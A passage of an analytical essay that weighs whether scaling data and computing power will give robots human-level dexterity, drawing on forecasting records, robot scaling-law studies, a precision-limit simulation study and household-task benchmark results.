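The 76% figure also leaves unclear whether respondents expected the inputs to run out or thought the method lacked something. Their answers depend heavily on what they counted as a current approach. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* (2019) used "current methods" to mean known techniques that involve no "qualitatively new ideas", but people could still disagree about what qualifies. Sutskever told Patel that if someone found a whole new way to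 train models, it would be unclear whether to call that scaling or just a better use of computing power. A researcher who expected such a discovery could reasonably have answered the survey either way.

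## The case that scale and ordinary engineering will be enough

Optimists about scale expect today's gaps to close without a fundamentally new idea. They think robots are a few years behind language models on the same path, and that more data, more computing power and steady improvements in method will make them dexterous. They argue partly from history, because researchers have often thought that a skill needed a specially designed system and then seen a general method learn it.

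### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton made the historical argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He describes how researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge of a problem into a system, which helps at first and then stops helping. Eventually a rival overtakes them by putting far more computation into learning or search (trying out many possibilities). This keeps happening because computation keeps getting cheaper, while researchers plan as if they will always have the same amount.

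In chess, most researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Programs beat top Go players about twenty years later, partly by learning from games they played against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition contest run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

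These examples are good evidence against hand-built solutions but weaker evidence about robots. A computer can play millions of games of Go against itself because the rules are exact, whereas simulators still get the forces on a shoelace wrong. The lesson also provides no timetable, and by Sutton's account, statistical methods took decades to dominate language processing.

Sutton's "bitter lesson" also doesn't clearly favour the companies that cite it. He told Patel in 2025 that general methods had "totally won" over symbolic AI, and that their success with language had surprised him. But he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which depend on human text, and he would count that as another bitter lesson. Teleoperated demonstrations are also human knowledge, so by the same reasoning robots that learn through practice should eventually outperform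 those that copy demonstrations. He also called the lesson an observation about one 70-year period that needn't hold for the next 70.

### Language, common sense and mathematics

Language is the favourite precedent of those who are optimistic about scaling. In a book extract published by Fortune (2026), the journalist Robert Wright describes the older idea that people would have to explicitly build the connection between words and meanings into a machine. Today's language models start without anything like a dictionary and learn to use words by predicting text. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2018 that it worked much better to start with "no linguistic knowledge whatsoever" and let the system learn its own.

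Sergey Levine, a roboticist at Berkeley, told Patel in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* (2025) that five years earlier researchers had basically no idea how to give a machine common sense. Now a model that sees a "slippery floor" sign can make a reasonable guess about what will happen to someone who walks there.

Mathematics is the most dramatic case. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, was about 2054. Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

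Scale produced these gains in different ways. The web already contained the text that taught models grammar and much of their common sense. Progress in mathematics also relied on reinforcement learning, which works especially well when a computer can check the answers. Dexterity has no comparable store of recordings and no checker as easy to run as the ones for proofs. Levine replies that physical mistakes are often easy to see. Someone who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may never find out, but a badly folded T-shirt is obvious and the robot can try again. Other physical mistakes, such as leaving a screw slightly too loose, are harder to notice.

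### Why robots might follow

Levine co-founded Physical Intelligence, a company that builds general models for controlling many kinds of robot. His colleague Karol Hausman argues in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* that robots are limited by their intelligence rather than their bodies. More than a decade ago, a person could clean a whole house by operating a robot remotely. Goldberg makes the same argument about surgical robots, and both arguments apply only to tasks that an operator can do by sight.

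The company's founders expect web data to supply much of the intelligence that robots lack. Hausman said that earlier robots trained entirely on robot data often failed at tasks that needed common sense, because that data would have had to cover everything. Pretraining on web images and text already gives a model a good deal of information about kitchens, for example.

Levine estimated that his company's robot data was 10 to 100 times smaller than the datasets used to train models on images and text together. That gap is far smaller than Goldberg's factor of 100,000, although Levine warned that such comparisons are difficult because successive moments in a robot recording are so alike. He doesn't know how much data robots will need, but like Goldberg, he thinks it is more useful to ask how much they need before they can do paid work and collect the rest on the job.

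The optimists' most important argument is that skills may combine. Levine's example is a language model that can write a recipe in the phonetic alphabet, though dictionaries use that alphabet only to show how single words sound. Suppose a robot has to perform 50 actions on 200 kinds of object. Learning each pair on its own would take 10,000 sets of demonstrations. If the robot could learn the actions and objects separately and combine them, about 250 might be enough, and each new action would add 200 tasks. Levine says in BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain* that once a model starts to recombine what it has learned, its capabilities rise faster than the amount of data.

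Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) offers early evidence for this case. The model folded laundry with a pair of industrial arms for which the company had collected no folding data, though it couldn't finish loading an air fryer until someone talked it through the steps. The company searched its training data and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer. The Decoder points out that it is hard to tell whether such a model is recombining skills or reproducing something similar from its training data.

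Even if skills combine, this mostly increases the number of tasks a robot can attempt. A robot that drops one object in ten could still do so across all 10,000 tasks. Combining skills would do a lot to close Goldberg's data gap, but it doesn't address Brooks's objection that the recordings leave out touch.

### What counts as ordinary engineering

Physical Intelligence doesn't expect size alone to be enough. Between January 2025 and March 2026, it announced a way of encoding movements that made training five times faster, a method for improving its models with reinforcement learning, and a memory for tasks longer than ten minutes. Pooling data from different robots, human videos and earlier models' attempts gave poor results, so its researchers had to add labels for things such as the speed and quality of each attempt.

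Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence told Sequoia Capital that future models might need more cameras and a longer context, and that he wouldn't be surprised if the company had replaced the pretrained core of its model within five or six years. His colleague Levine doesn't think success requires "profoundly, deeply different ideas", but he says combining known ideas correctly can be just as difficult as inventing new ones.

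This makes the claim hard to refute. If a robot learned to button shirts after engineers gave it sensitive fingertips and trained it on recordings of touch, Levine could call that ordinary engineering, and Brooks could say it was what he had been asking for. The sceptics' claim is equally hard to refute if they can call any change that works a new idea.

A date or a measurable quantity would make the claim easier to test. In September 2025, Levine's median estimate was five years until robots could run a household on their own. The amount of data needed for each new task is another good test, because it should fall as general models improve. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) reports that general models substantially reduce it. Published figures for this amount across several generations of models would be much stronger evidence than a product announcement. If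 the amount stayed flat while the training data grew tenfold, the argument from combining skills would be much weaker.

### The sceptics' record since 2023

Ramani and Wang's 2023 essay in The Gradient claimed that fine motor control lags far behind language. That is still true, but their shoelace example went out of date in 2024, when Google DeepMind showed two robot arms tying a shoelace.

They also wrote that another tenfold increase in computing power would require spending hundreds of billions of dollars more on hardware, and quoted an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis that called this "not practical". They didn't say what the increase was measured from, but by 2025 the largest training runs had used more than ten times the computing power of GPT-4, the leading model when they wrote, according to public estimates. Companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on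 AI hardware, so the essay was wrong mainly about their willingness to pay. The SemiAnalysis article was also about a limit for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token, and its title predicted that GPT-4 would break past that limit.

Ramani and Wang cited a warning that high-quality text might run out by 2026. The date is still uncertain, with the later forecast for all public text ranging from 2026 to 2032, but the expected slowdown hasn't happened. Developers found other ways to improve their models, including more reinforcement learning and more computation when answering. Ramani and Wang also thought it "telling" that OpenAI would not train GPT-5 for some time, and suggested that the company might be losing faith in scale, but OpenAI released the model in August 2025.

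These claims have held up poorly as reasons to expect a technical slowdown. Ramani and Wang did, however, call the problems unsolved, not insoluble, and allowed that breakthroughs might come at any time. Their main conclusion, about economic growth, has held up so far. Todd reports no large effects on GDP or employment by October 2026. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, the commentator Richard Hanania writes that people who expected AI to improve very fast were clearly right, which makes the lack of disruption more puzzling.

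### Self-driving cars and radiologists

Optimists also have a poor forecasting record. Ramani and Wang report that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reviewed 31 predictions about self-driving cars that industry insiders had made since 1960. All 27 that had resolved by 2023 were wrong, and Elon Musk had made eight of them.

This count is weaker evidence than it looks, because the predictions were all about the arrival of one technology and a single delay could make all of them wrong. Also, until the technology arrives, the only predictions that can be scored are those whose deadlines have passed, and all of those are wrong. Even so, insiders made the same mistake about timing for decades.

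Google began its driverless car project in 2009, and Waymo, the company that grew out of it, now carries paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. Any sceptics who thought the technology would never work were wrong, but developing a limited service took well over a decade, and nearly all cars still have human drivers.

Levine gave Patel two main reasons why household robots might spread faster than self-driving cars. Machine vision handles unfamiliar scenes far better than it did in 2009, and mistakes in housework are usually less serious than mistakes on the road. Parents might let a child wash the dishes alone, but they wouldn't let a teenager learn to drive that way. A robot can therefore start with a narrow job, make mistakes and learn from them.

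That is a good reason to expect an early start, but a weaker guide to when robots will be able to do most housework. Springenberg acknowledges that many uses still have a very long tail of things that can go wrong, and such rare situations are a large part of what delayed self-driving cars. Hausman said in late 2025 that his company had already put robots to work commercially, which it had expected to take about five years. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company still had no revenue the following October. The founders also have a strong interest in the optimistic view because of the company's possible valuation.

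Hinton's forecast about radiologists failed in a different way, because it was fairly close about what machines would do but badly wrong about what would happen to the job. In 2016 he predicted that computers would replace radiologists within about five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes his explanation that faster and cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans, and that he had based his idea of the job on a former student who only read scans and never talked to people. He still thinks AI is taking over the reading, and estimates that US regulators have approved about a hundred systems for it.

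### Eighteen months of forecasts

Recent forecasts of AI capabilities have mostly underestimated progress. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts with actual progress over the 18 months to October 2026. He found that superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred.

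Todd was more optimistic than most, but AI's abilities still improved faster than he predicted. He expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. It reached 94% by September 2026. On a difficult programming test, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, but models reached 53% a year before that. However, his forecast of AI companies' revenue may prove too high.

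Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. He attributes much of his error to this uncertainty, which often led him to forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. Several of the misses therefore share a cause, much as the self-driving ones did.

Whether AI seems overhyped also depends on which forecasts are checked. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions, and only one of the five it had settled by August was correct. The failures included Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five is a very small sample, and predictions that attract attention tend to be extreme. But someone who followed only the headlines could reasonably conclude that AI was overhyped, while someone who followed Todd's numerical forecasts would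 conclude the opposite.

### From past forecasts to the next one

These records don't give reliable odds. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule of thumb, the chance of success after n failures and no successes is 1/(n + 2). After 27 failed predictions about self-driving, the next one would have about a 3% chance of coming true. Yet a prediction in 2023 that driverless taxis would serve several American cities by 2026 would have come true. The same rule gives an 80% chance that the next bottleneck will be overcome, after grammar, common sense and mathematics. That estimate is no more reliable, because people chose those three examples after they had been overcome.

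In these examples, forecasters mostly underestimated how well software would do on tests and overestimated how soon machines would take over driving or a whole profession. Dexterity has something in common with both, because robot models benefit directly from progress in language and vision, but robots gather experience in real time and have to be reliable before anyone will depend on them. The record therefore gives equally good reason to doubt that current methods will never achieve dexterity and to doubt forecasts that they will do so soon.

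Todd suggests, as a rough correction, reading a six-month forecast from the leader of an AI company as six to eighteen months. The same correction turns Levine's five-year estimate for robots that can run a household into a range of 2030 to 2040. This may still be too optimistic, because the correction is based mostly on software. The range includes Levine's own date, but it also extends several years past 2036, when Brooks expects robot hands to still be "pathetic" compared with human ones.

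## Does more data buy dexterity and precision?

In tests on real robots, several teams found that more data improved performance with unfamiliar objects, places and tasks. It is less clear how much it helps with precision. A 2026 simulation study found that the number of demonstrations a robot needs rises very steeply as the task leaves less room for error.

These studies use two kinds of measure, prediction error and success rate on a real robot. To measure prediction error, researchers give a model new recordings, have it predict the next movements of the hand or gripper, and compare the prediction with what the person did. This is quick because no robot has to move. Success rate matters more, but it takes so long to measure that researchers often rely on 10 or 20 attempts per task.

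### Variety and repetition

In 2024 Fanqi Lin and colleagues studied how well robots handle unfamiliar objects and places. *The Curse of Precision* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as a power law in which performance in new settings improved predictably with the number of different environments and objects in the training data. More demonstrations in the same settings soon stopped helping, according to *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026). A team recording 1,000 demonstrations of pouring would therefore probably do better to record a few in each of many kitchens.

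Physical Intelligence got a similar result by leaving out parts of the training data for its π0.5 model. Only about 400 hours of that data came from the type of robot used in the tests. On tests that resembled the training data, the full model followed instructions 86% of the time. This fell to 66% without recordings from stationary robots in many other homes, and to 74% without the company's older data from other kinds of robot. Removing a source also reduces the total amount of data, so these tests don't fully separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. But they show that a robot can learn from recordings of quite different machines.

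### Learning from human hands

Recording people's hands is a much cheaper way to collect varied data than recording robots. Zheng and colleagues tested whether such video can teach a robot to use its fingers by pretraining models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of it, mostly filmed in first person. Software estimated how the camera wearer's wrists and fingers moved, then converted the finger movements into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 degrees of freedom. Each model then learned five tasks from teleoperated demonstrations, 100 for most tasks and 20 for the easiest. The tasks were rolling up a shirt, separating one card from a deck, moving fruit with tongs, unscrewing bottle caps and transferring liquid with a syringe.

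The average score on the real robot rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000. The score includes credit for partial progress, so 0.71 doesn't mean the robot finished 71% of its attempts. For example, a robot that grasps a bottle but never turns the cap gets 0.1.

Prediction error also fell steadily, following the formula

L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln D

where L is the error and D is the amount of video. Zheng and colleagues give D in hours, but the formula would then produce a negative error at 20,000 hours, which is impossible for the squared error they used. It gives sensible values if D is in thousands of hours, with the error falling from 0.024 to about 0.015 over the range they tested. On that reading, every doubling of the video reduces the error by about 0.002. The paper reports no sign of diminishing returns, but this is true only per doubling, since each extra hour contributes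 less than the one before. The formula also reaches zero error at around 3 million hours, so the trend must flatten before then.

This is evidence against a strong version of Brooks's argument that video is the wrong data for dexterity. The model had no touch data, either in the human video or when controlling the robot, but its finger skills still improved with more video. If the lack of touch limits performance on these tasks, 20,000 hours of video is not enough to reach that limit. The experiment can't show how far away the limit is, and a robot that scores 0.71 with partial credit is still far from reliable.

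Finger movements were an important part of the training data. When the researchers kept only the wrist movements, the robot often gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too early. A small amount of closely matched data also helped. The researchers recorded about 50 hours of people and 4 hours of robots doing similar tasks in front of the same arrangement of cameras. After this extra training, a model could learn to fold a shirt from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, with a success rate of 88%, and its success rate at unscrewing water bottles was 55%. Models that lacked either the large video collection or the matched recordings failed at both tasks.

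Physical Intelligence reported in December 2025 that robot models become able to transfer skills from human video as they scale. If so, human video may become more useful as these models improve.

### When better predictions don't make a better robot

*IronMind* (2026), by a team at XPENG Robotics, shows that prediction error and task success can respond differently to more data. The team pretrained models on 250 to 10,000 hours of data, mostly first-person human video, then trained them further on about 40,000 teleoperated episodes from its own humanoid. Prediction error fell smoothly with each increase in pretraining data. But on six real-robot tasks with unfamiliar objects or instructions, such as putting grapes in the left basket, models pretrained on 5,000 hours or less succeeded at most 11.7% of the time, while the 10,000-hour model succeeded 55% of the time.

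Because errors compound, a smooth improvement in skill can cause a jump like this. If a task has four stages and the chance of completing each one rises from 58% to 86%, the chance of completing all four rises from 11% to 55%.

That probably isn't the whole explanation, because a more gradual measure jumped as well. The team measured the angle between the direction the model moved the hand and the direction of the target. It averaged 48 degrees with 250 hours of data, 41 with 5,000 and 26 with 10,000. The last 5,000 hours may have contained something especially useful, or that training run may have gone unusually well. Ten attempts per task were enough to show that the largest model was much better, but the team would need more models to find out why.

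Better predictions can even accompany worse performance. In a separate test, the team also trained the model to predict depth, the content of the image and future video frames. Its predicted hand movements were then off target by an average of 22.6 cm, down from 27.6 cm. But on the real robot, this kind of training lowered the success rate from 55% to 32%.

The effect of a small error depends on where it happens. A hand that is 5 mm off course in mid-air can correct itself, but the same error at the edge of a hole can ruin the attempt. For this reason, Xu and colleagues decided against using prediction error, which they found didn't reliably track success. In EgoScale, however, prediction error and success did improve together. Scaling laws for prediction error are therefore encouraging, but they can't replace tests on robots.

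### Half a million hours

The largest collections of robot training data now come mainly from people wearing or holding recording devices. For *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), Xiaomi collected over 100,000 hours of data from people doing tasks with handheld grippers fitted with cameras. It then adapted the model to robot bodies using about 10,000 hours of other data, mostly from robots.

Xiaomi's published scaling curves cover only the first fifth of that collection. Xiaomi trained a 5-billion-parameter model on 2,500, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours, and its prediction error fell with each increase. At 20,000 hours, increasing the model's size from 2.6 billion to 10.5 billion parameters made less difference than adding data did. With more data, the success rate on real robots in unfamiliar places rose from about 25% to 75%, according to The Decoder's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1 shows that more data beats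 bigger models*.

The start-up Generalist has collected even more. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, describes a model trained on 270,000 hours, with another 10,000 hours arriving each week. The company fitted a power law to its prediction error:

L = (K/D)^a

Here D is the amount of pretraining data, and K and a are constants that differ from task to task. Unlike the Chinchilla formula, this one has no term for a minimum error, so it implies that enough data would eventually remove all the error. A good fit over the range tested doesn't prove that it would.

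Generalist also found that more pretraining raised success rates on real robots, in tests where the evaluators didn't know which model they were testing. But the best results, up to 99% on some tasks, also required a lot of practice data for the particular task, of which the company had over 550 hours. Models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving as the data grew, while those with 6 billion or more kept improving. A plateau can therefore mean that the model is too small, and that a larger one would still improve with more data.

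Generalist followed this in April 2026 with GEN-1, pretrained on more than 500,000 hours of data from wearable devices and no robot data. On three tasks (servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones), average success rose from 64% for GEN-0 to 99%, with only about an hour of robot data for each task. We can't attribute this improvement to data alone, because the company also changed its pretraining methods, added reinforcement learning and altered how the model runs on the robot. It hasn't published a version of GEN-1 in which only the amount of data changed.

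| Model | Date | Hours of pretraining data | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| *IronMind* | September 2026 | over 10,000 | First-person human video |
| EgoScale (Zheng and colleagues) | February 2026 | 20,854 | First-person human video |
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | July 2026 | over 100,000 | Handheld grippers |
| GEN-0 (Generalist) | November 2025 | 270,000 | Wearable devices |
| GEN-1 (Generalist) | April 2026 | over 500,000 | Wearable devices |

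Half a million hours is about 57 years of recordings, compared with one year in the robot dataset Goldberg used to estimate the data gap. This somewhat overstates the difference, because his figure covered only recordings that included a robot's motor commands. Still, cheap devices have made data collection much faster than he assumed.

Robots also now need less data for each new task, as optimists about scale predicted. In some tests, GEN-1 matched GEN-0 with a tenth of the task-specific data. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026) describes a model that can attempt a task after a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, without further training. It succeeded 59% of the time across ten tasks, which included opening jars and taking money out of a wallet. With five minutes of demonstrations and ten small updates to its parameters, it succeeded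 83% of the time. These tasks were short and simple, and 83% is too low for most jobs. But the results are good evidence that pretraining on varied data lets robots learn new skills from less data.

### The curse of precision

None of these tests varied how accurately the robot had to work. Xu and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University, did so in a simulator, where they could change the tolerance of a task and leave everything else alone. They trained more than 100 models on three tasks:

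- A robot arm puts a square peg into a square hole, with a clearance of 4 to 10 mm.
- The arm stacks two slender blocks. Half the width of their square base is between 4 and 10 mm, and narrower blocks fall over more easily.
- The arm rolls a ball so that it passes through a distant circular target with a radius of 35 to 200 mm.

Every model learned only by imitation. A program that knew the exact position of every object produced the demonstrations for the peg and the blocks, and a model trained by reinforcement learning produced those for the ball. The training sets contained, for example, 200, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 demonstrations. Xu and colleagues tested each model repeatedly during training, with 100 attempts each time, and averaged its three best results. Using only the best results makes the success rates slightly too high, but it should affect all the models similarly.

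At any fixed tolerance, the failure rate fell as a power of the number of demonstrations, but the exponent depended heavily on the tolerance. For the peg with 10 mm of clearance it was 0.72, so halving the failures took about 2.6 times as many demonstrations. At 4 mm it was 0.19, and halving the failures took about 38 times as many. For the narrowest blocks it was only 0.06, so halving the failures would take roughly 100,000 times as many. More demonstrations still improved the robot, but collecting enough to make it much better would be impractical.

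Xu and colleagues then asked how many demonstrations a robot needs to reach a chosen success rate. Their answer is the formula

ln N = m/(P − c) + n

N is the number of demonstrations needed, and P is the tolerance, which for the peg is the clearance in millimetres. The constant c is the tightest tolerance the system could approach, however much data it had. As P gets close to c, the fraction grows without limit, and N grows exponentially with the fraction. The constant m sets how strongly tighter tolerances increase N, and n sets how many demonstrations a very loose task needs.

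For the peg task at a 50% success rate, the fitted values are m = 8.59, n = 7.62 and c = 2.35 mm.

- With 10 mm of clearance, ln N = 8.59/7.65 + 7.62 = 8.74, so the robot needs about 6,300 demonstrations.
- With 5 mm, ln N = 8.59/2.65 + 7.62 = 10.86, or about 52,000 demonstrations.
- With 4 mm, ln N = 8.59/1.65 + 7.62 = 12.83, or about 370,000 demonstrations.

Halving the clearance from 10 mm to 5 mm multiplies the number of demonstrations needed for a 50% success rate by eight, and going from 5 mm to 4 mm multiplies it by another seven. At 3 mm, which is outside the range tested, the formula gives about 1.1 billion demonstrations. At 2.35 mm, it implies that no number would be enough.

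### How solid is the law?

These numbers are partly extrapolated and deserve some caution. Xu and colleagues fitted power laws to the failure rates, then extended them to their target success rate. The published power laws imply lower requirements than the published formula does: about 3,000 demonstrations at 10 mm, 24,000 at 5 mm and 47,000 at 4 mm. The difference at 4 mm is eightfold, which rounding can't explain.

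The lower figures also weaken the case for a strict limit. At 50% success, they fit a plain power law, with N growing roughly as 1/P³, at least as well as they fit the formula with c in it. Under a plain power law, the number of demonstrations needed keeps rising as P shrinks, but there is no limit to the precision that more data can achieve. At 90% success, the number needed does rise steeply near 4 mm, as it would if there were a limit, but by then it is in the hundreds of millions, which is a very long extrapolation from training sets of a few thousand. So the study gives good evidence that greater precision takes many more demonstrations, and weaker evidence that more data eventually stops helping.

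The study was also limited to simulation, and simulators are least reliable where surfaces touch. Its policies learned only by imitating demonstrations, without any trial and error. They were also trained from scratch on each task, and a model pretrained on 500,000 hours of varied handling might need far fewer demonstrations. Nobody appears to have tested this on a real robot by tightening the tolerance step by step.

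### Moving the limit

Whatever its exact status, c was not a fixed property of the task. Xu and colleagues changed one part of the peg experiment at a time and re-estimated c each time.

| Set-up | Estimated limit c |
|---|---|
| No camera on the wrist | 3.85 mm |
| Original system | 2.35 mm |
| Cleaner demonstrations | 1.27 mm |
| Less variation between scenes | 1.00 mm |

Without the wrist camera, the model had to judge the gap from a fixed camera further away, and a 4 mm clearance was already close to its limit. This fits the view that what a robot can sense limits how small its errors can get. Brooks would expect touch to lower that limit further, but Xu and colleagues gave their robot only cameras, depth readings and the position of its own arm, so their experiment couldn't measure how much touch would help.

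The result for cleaner demonstrations is more surprising. The demonstrator in the original experiment stopped at the entrance to the hole and realigned the peg twice before pushing it in, and at 5 mm of clearance it succeeded about 98% of the time. Its replacement pushed the peg straight in and succeeded only about half the time, but the researchers discarded its failures. Models trained on the replacement's demonstrations had a much lower limit, probably because the original demonstrator did different things in situations that looked the same. When the peg was at the entrance, the next move was sometimes to realign and sometimes to push, and the current image didn't show which was right. A model with a memory of its recent actions might not have had this problem.

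If m and n stayed the same, lowering c from 2.35 to 1.27 mm would reduce the number of demonstrations needed at 3 mm from 1.1 billion to about 290,000. This is only an illustration, because m and n would probably change too. But it shows why a team working close to its limit should look at its sensors and demonstrations before paying for more recordings of the same kind.

The last row of the table matters most for general-purpose robots. In the original experiment, the size and angle of the objects and the position of the hole all varied. When only the starting positions varied, the limit fell to 1.00 mm. Breadth and precision therefore compete to some extent, because it is harder for a robot to be exact when it has to handle many different situations. Factories have long avoided this problem by keeping everything in a known place, so that engineers can program precise movements from a model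 of the robot and its surroundings, with no training data. Jobs that need both breadth and precision, such as repairing an unfamiliar appliance, are the difficult ones, and even the best of these four set-ups did not get below a millimetre.

Reinforcement learning is the other obvious way to shift the curve. A robot that practises gains experience where its own attempts fail, such as at the edge of the hole, whereas a demonstrator who rarely misses provides few examples of recovery. Physical Intelligence designed its reinforcement learning method to raise success rates and speed on real tasks, and GEN-1 also learned from experience. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects robots to follow the same path as language models, with large-scale imitation first and then reinforcement learning in simulation. For precise work, that plan depends on simulators that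 model contact forces accurately, or on enough practice with real objects to correct the simulators' errors.

The scaling studies suggest that breadth is the kind of problem Goldberg described, where progress depends on collecting enough varied data, and companies are now collecting it much faster than he assumed. Precision seems closer to the problem Brooks described, in which more recordings of the same kind bring little improvement until the robot can sense more or learn in another way. Another half a million hours of wearable recordings would probably let robots attempt many more tasks, but it is much less certain that they would help a robot fit a peg into a tight hole.

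## What robots can do now, and how reliably

Robots can now put a key in a lock, an everyday version of fitting a peg into a tight hole, but they don't succeed every time. They have learned many other household and factory tasks, often with only cameras and simple grippers. But they rarely succeed often enough to work without a person on call.

### Fifteen household tasks

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, offered medals to the first robots to do 15 household tasks. Robots could already fold towels by copying a few hundred demonstrations, but he thought towels happened to suit them because folding one doesn't require strong wrists, independent fingers, a sense of touch or accuracy finer than about a centimetre. He chose tasks he expected to require at least some of these.

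A general-purpose robot had to do each task on its own, in an uncut video at normal speed, and could take up to ten times as long as Holson took. This table lists the tasks and the first teams to report doing them.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push open a door with a round knob (IHMC Robotics) | Push through a self-closing door (unclaimed) | Pull open a self-closing door and go through (Physical Intelligence) |
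| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt (Physical Intelligence) | Turn a sock inside out (Physical Intelligence) | Hang up a dress shirt and button it (unclaimed) |
| Tools | Clean a window with a spray and paper towels (Physical Intelligence) | Make a peanut butter sandwich (Physical Intelligence) | Use a key (Physical Intelligence, with both grippers) |
| Fingertips | Roll up matching socks (Sunday Robotics) | Use a dog-waste bag (Physical Intelligence) | Peel an orange without tools (unclaimed) |
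| Wet work | Wipe a counter with a sponge (Physical Intelligence) | Clean peanut butter off its own gripper (Physical Intelligence) | Wash a greasy pan (Physical Intelligence) |

Holson had expected the hardest tasks to take a year or more, but robots completed most of the list within about three months. According to Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), the company fine-tuned one general model separately for each task, usually with less than nine hours of data. Its robots completed ten tasks, not counting peeling an orange, which one did with a metal tool that the rules didn't allow. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* gives the total as 11, which probably includes the orange.

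Holson's follow-up post, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, listed the tasks that were still unclaimed. A robot had already managed the harder pull door, so the push door may have been unclaimed only because no one had tried it. Physical Intelligence's gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirtsleeve and the wrong shape to peel an orange. Holson also kept a medal open for a robot that could take a key and unlock a door using only one hand. According to Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics*, a Chinese company has since reported peeling oranges, and doing the tasks it entered up to 35% faster than Physical Intelligence.

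Winning a medal requires only one video of a successful attempt. By Physical Intelligence's own figures, its robots succeeded in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through a task, on average. A robot with a 52% success rate has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, so a medal is evidence that a robot can do a task, but not that it can do it reliably. The company hadn't tried to maximize the success rate, for instance by adding reinforcement learning.

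It also fine-tuned a model that had learned from images and text but had no general robot training. That model failed at every task, getting only 9% of the way through on average. A few hours of data per task were evidently enough only because the main model had already learned a lot about handling objects.

### Judging force by sight

Holson had thought robots would need force sensors to turn a key or spread peanut butter. He learned on a visit to Physical Intelligence that its robots had none, and told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do. A camera on the robot's wrist shows the rubber fingertips bending and the knife pressing into the bread, and the model can learn to estimate force from these images, much as Goldberg suggested surgeons do.

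The robots learned several tasks that depend on contact, and they did so without any touch data. Like the human-video results of Zheng and colleagues, this is evidence against the strong version of Brooks's argument.

This result doesn't show whether robots can do without touch when a camera can't see the contact. Holson says nobody knows yet how a robot would find keys in a pocket without it. Brooks's forecast was also about humanoid hands, which have many more joints to control than the two-fingered grippers that Physical Intelligence used. We can learn little about touch from the company's failures with the shirt and the orange, because the shape of the gripper was the obstacle. Touch could also turn a robot that succeeds 52% of the time into one that nearly always does.

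Holson's second, harder list includes separating an egg yolk, putting a cover on a duvet, sorting a hand of cards and hammering a nail. Nature Portfolio's *博尔特也拦不住这届机器人，但它们还不会钉钉子* (2026) describes robots trying to hammer nails at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026. One robot there beat Usain Bolt's 100-metre world record, but robots struggled to drive nails into wood, and some attempts failed even when a team member wearing gloves controlled every movement.

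Karen Liu, a computer scientist at Stanford University, explained that a sprinting robot can follow a planned trajectory that specifies the torque required at every millisecond. Tools are harder because a robot hand touches the handle over only a small area, making it difficult to apply force. Hausman's view that robots are limited mainly by their intelligence fits window cleaning better than hammering, because a robot that fails even when a person controls it needs better hands, better feedback to the operator, or both.

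### Fingers and grippers

Google DeepMind has tested the same model with both hands and grippers. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced a vision-language-action model that can control a whole humanoid. The humanoid, Apptronik's Apollo 2, had five-fingered hands with 22 degrees of freedom for delicate work. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports these success rates from DeepMind's own tests in July 2026.

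| Equipment | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Five-fingered hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| | Tie a bin bag | 44% |
| | Seal a ziplock bag | 40% |
| | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Two-fingered grippers | Insert objects precisely | 89.6% |
| | Gather sets of tools | 78.9% |
| | Pick up and place objects | 74.2% |

The two bulb results are especially informative because the hand and the object are the same in both. A bulb already in its socket is lined up with the thread, so the robot only has to grip and turn. To screw a bulb in, the robot first has to line it up, and a small error at the start can jam the thread. This is probably the same problem that Xu and colleagues found with their simulated peg.

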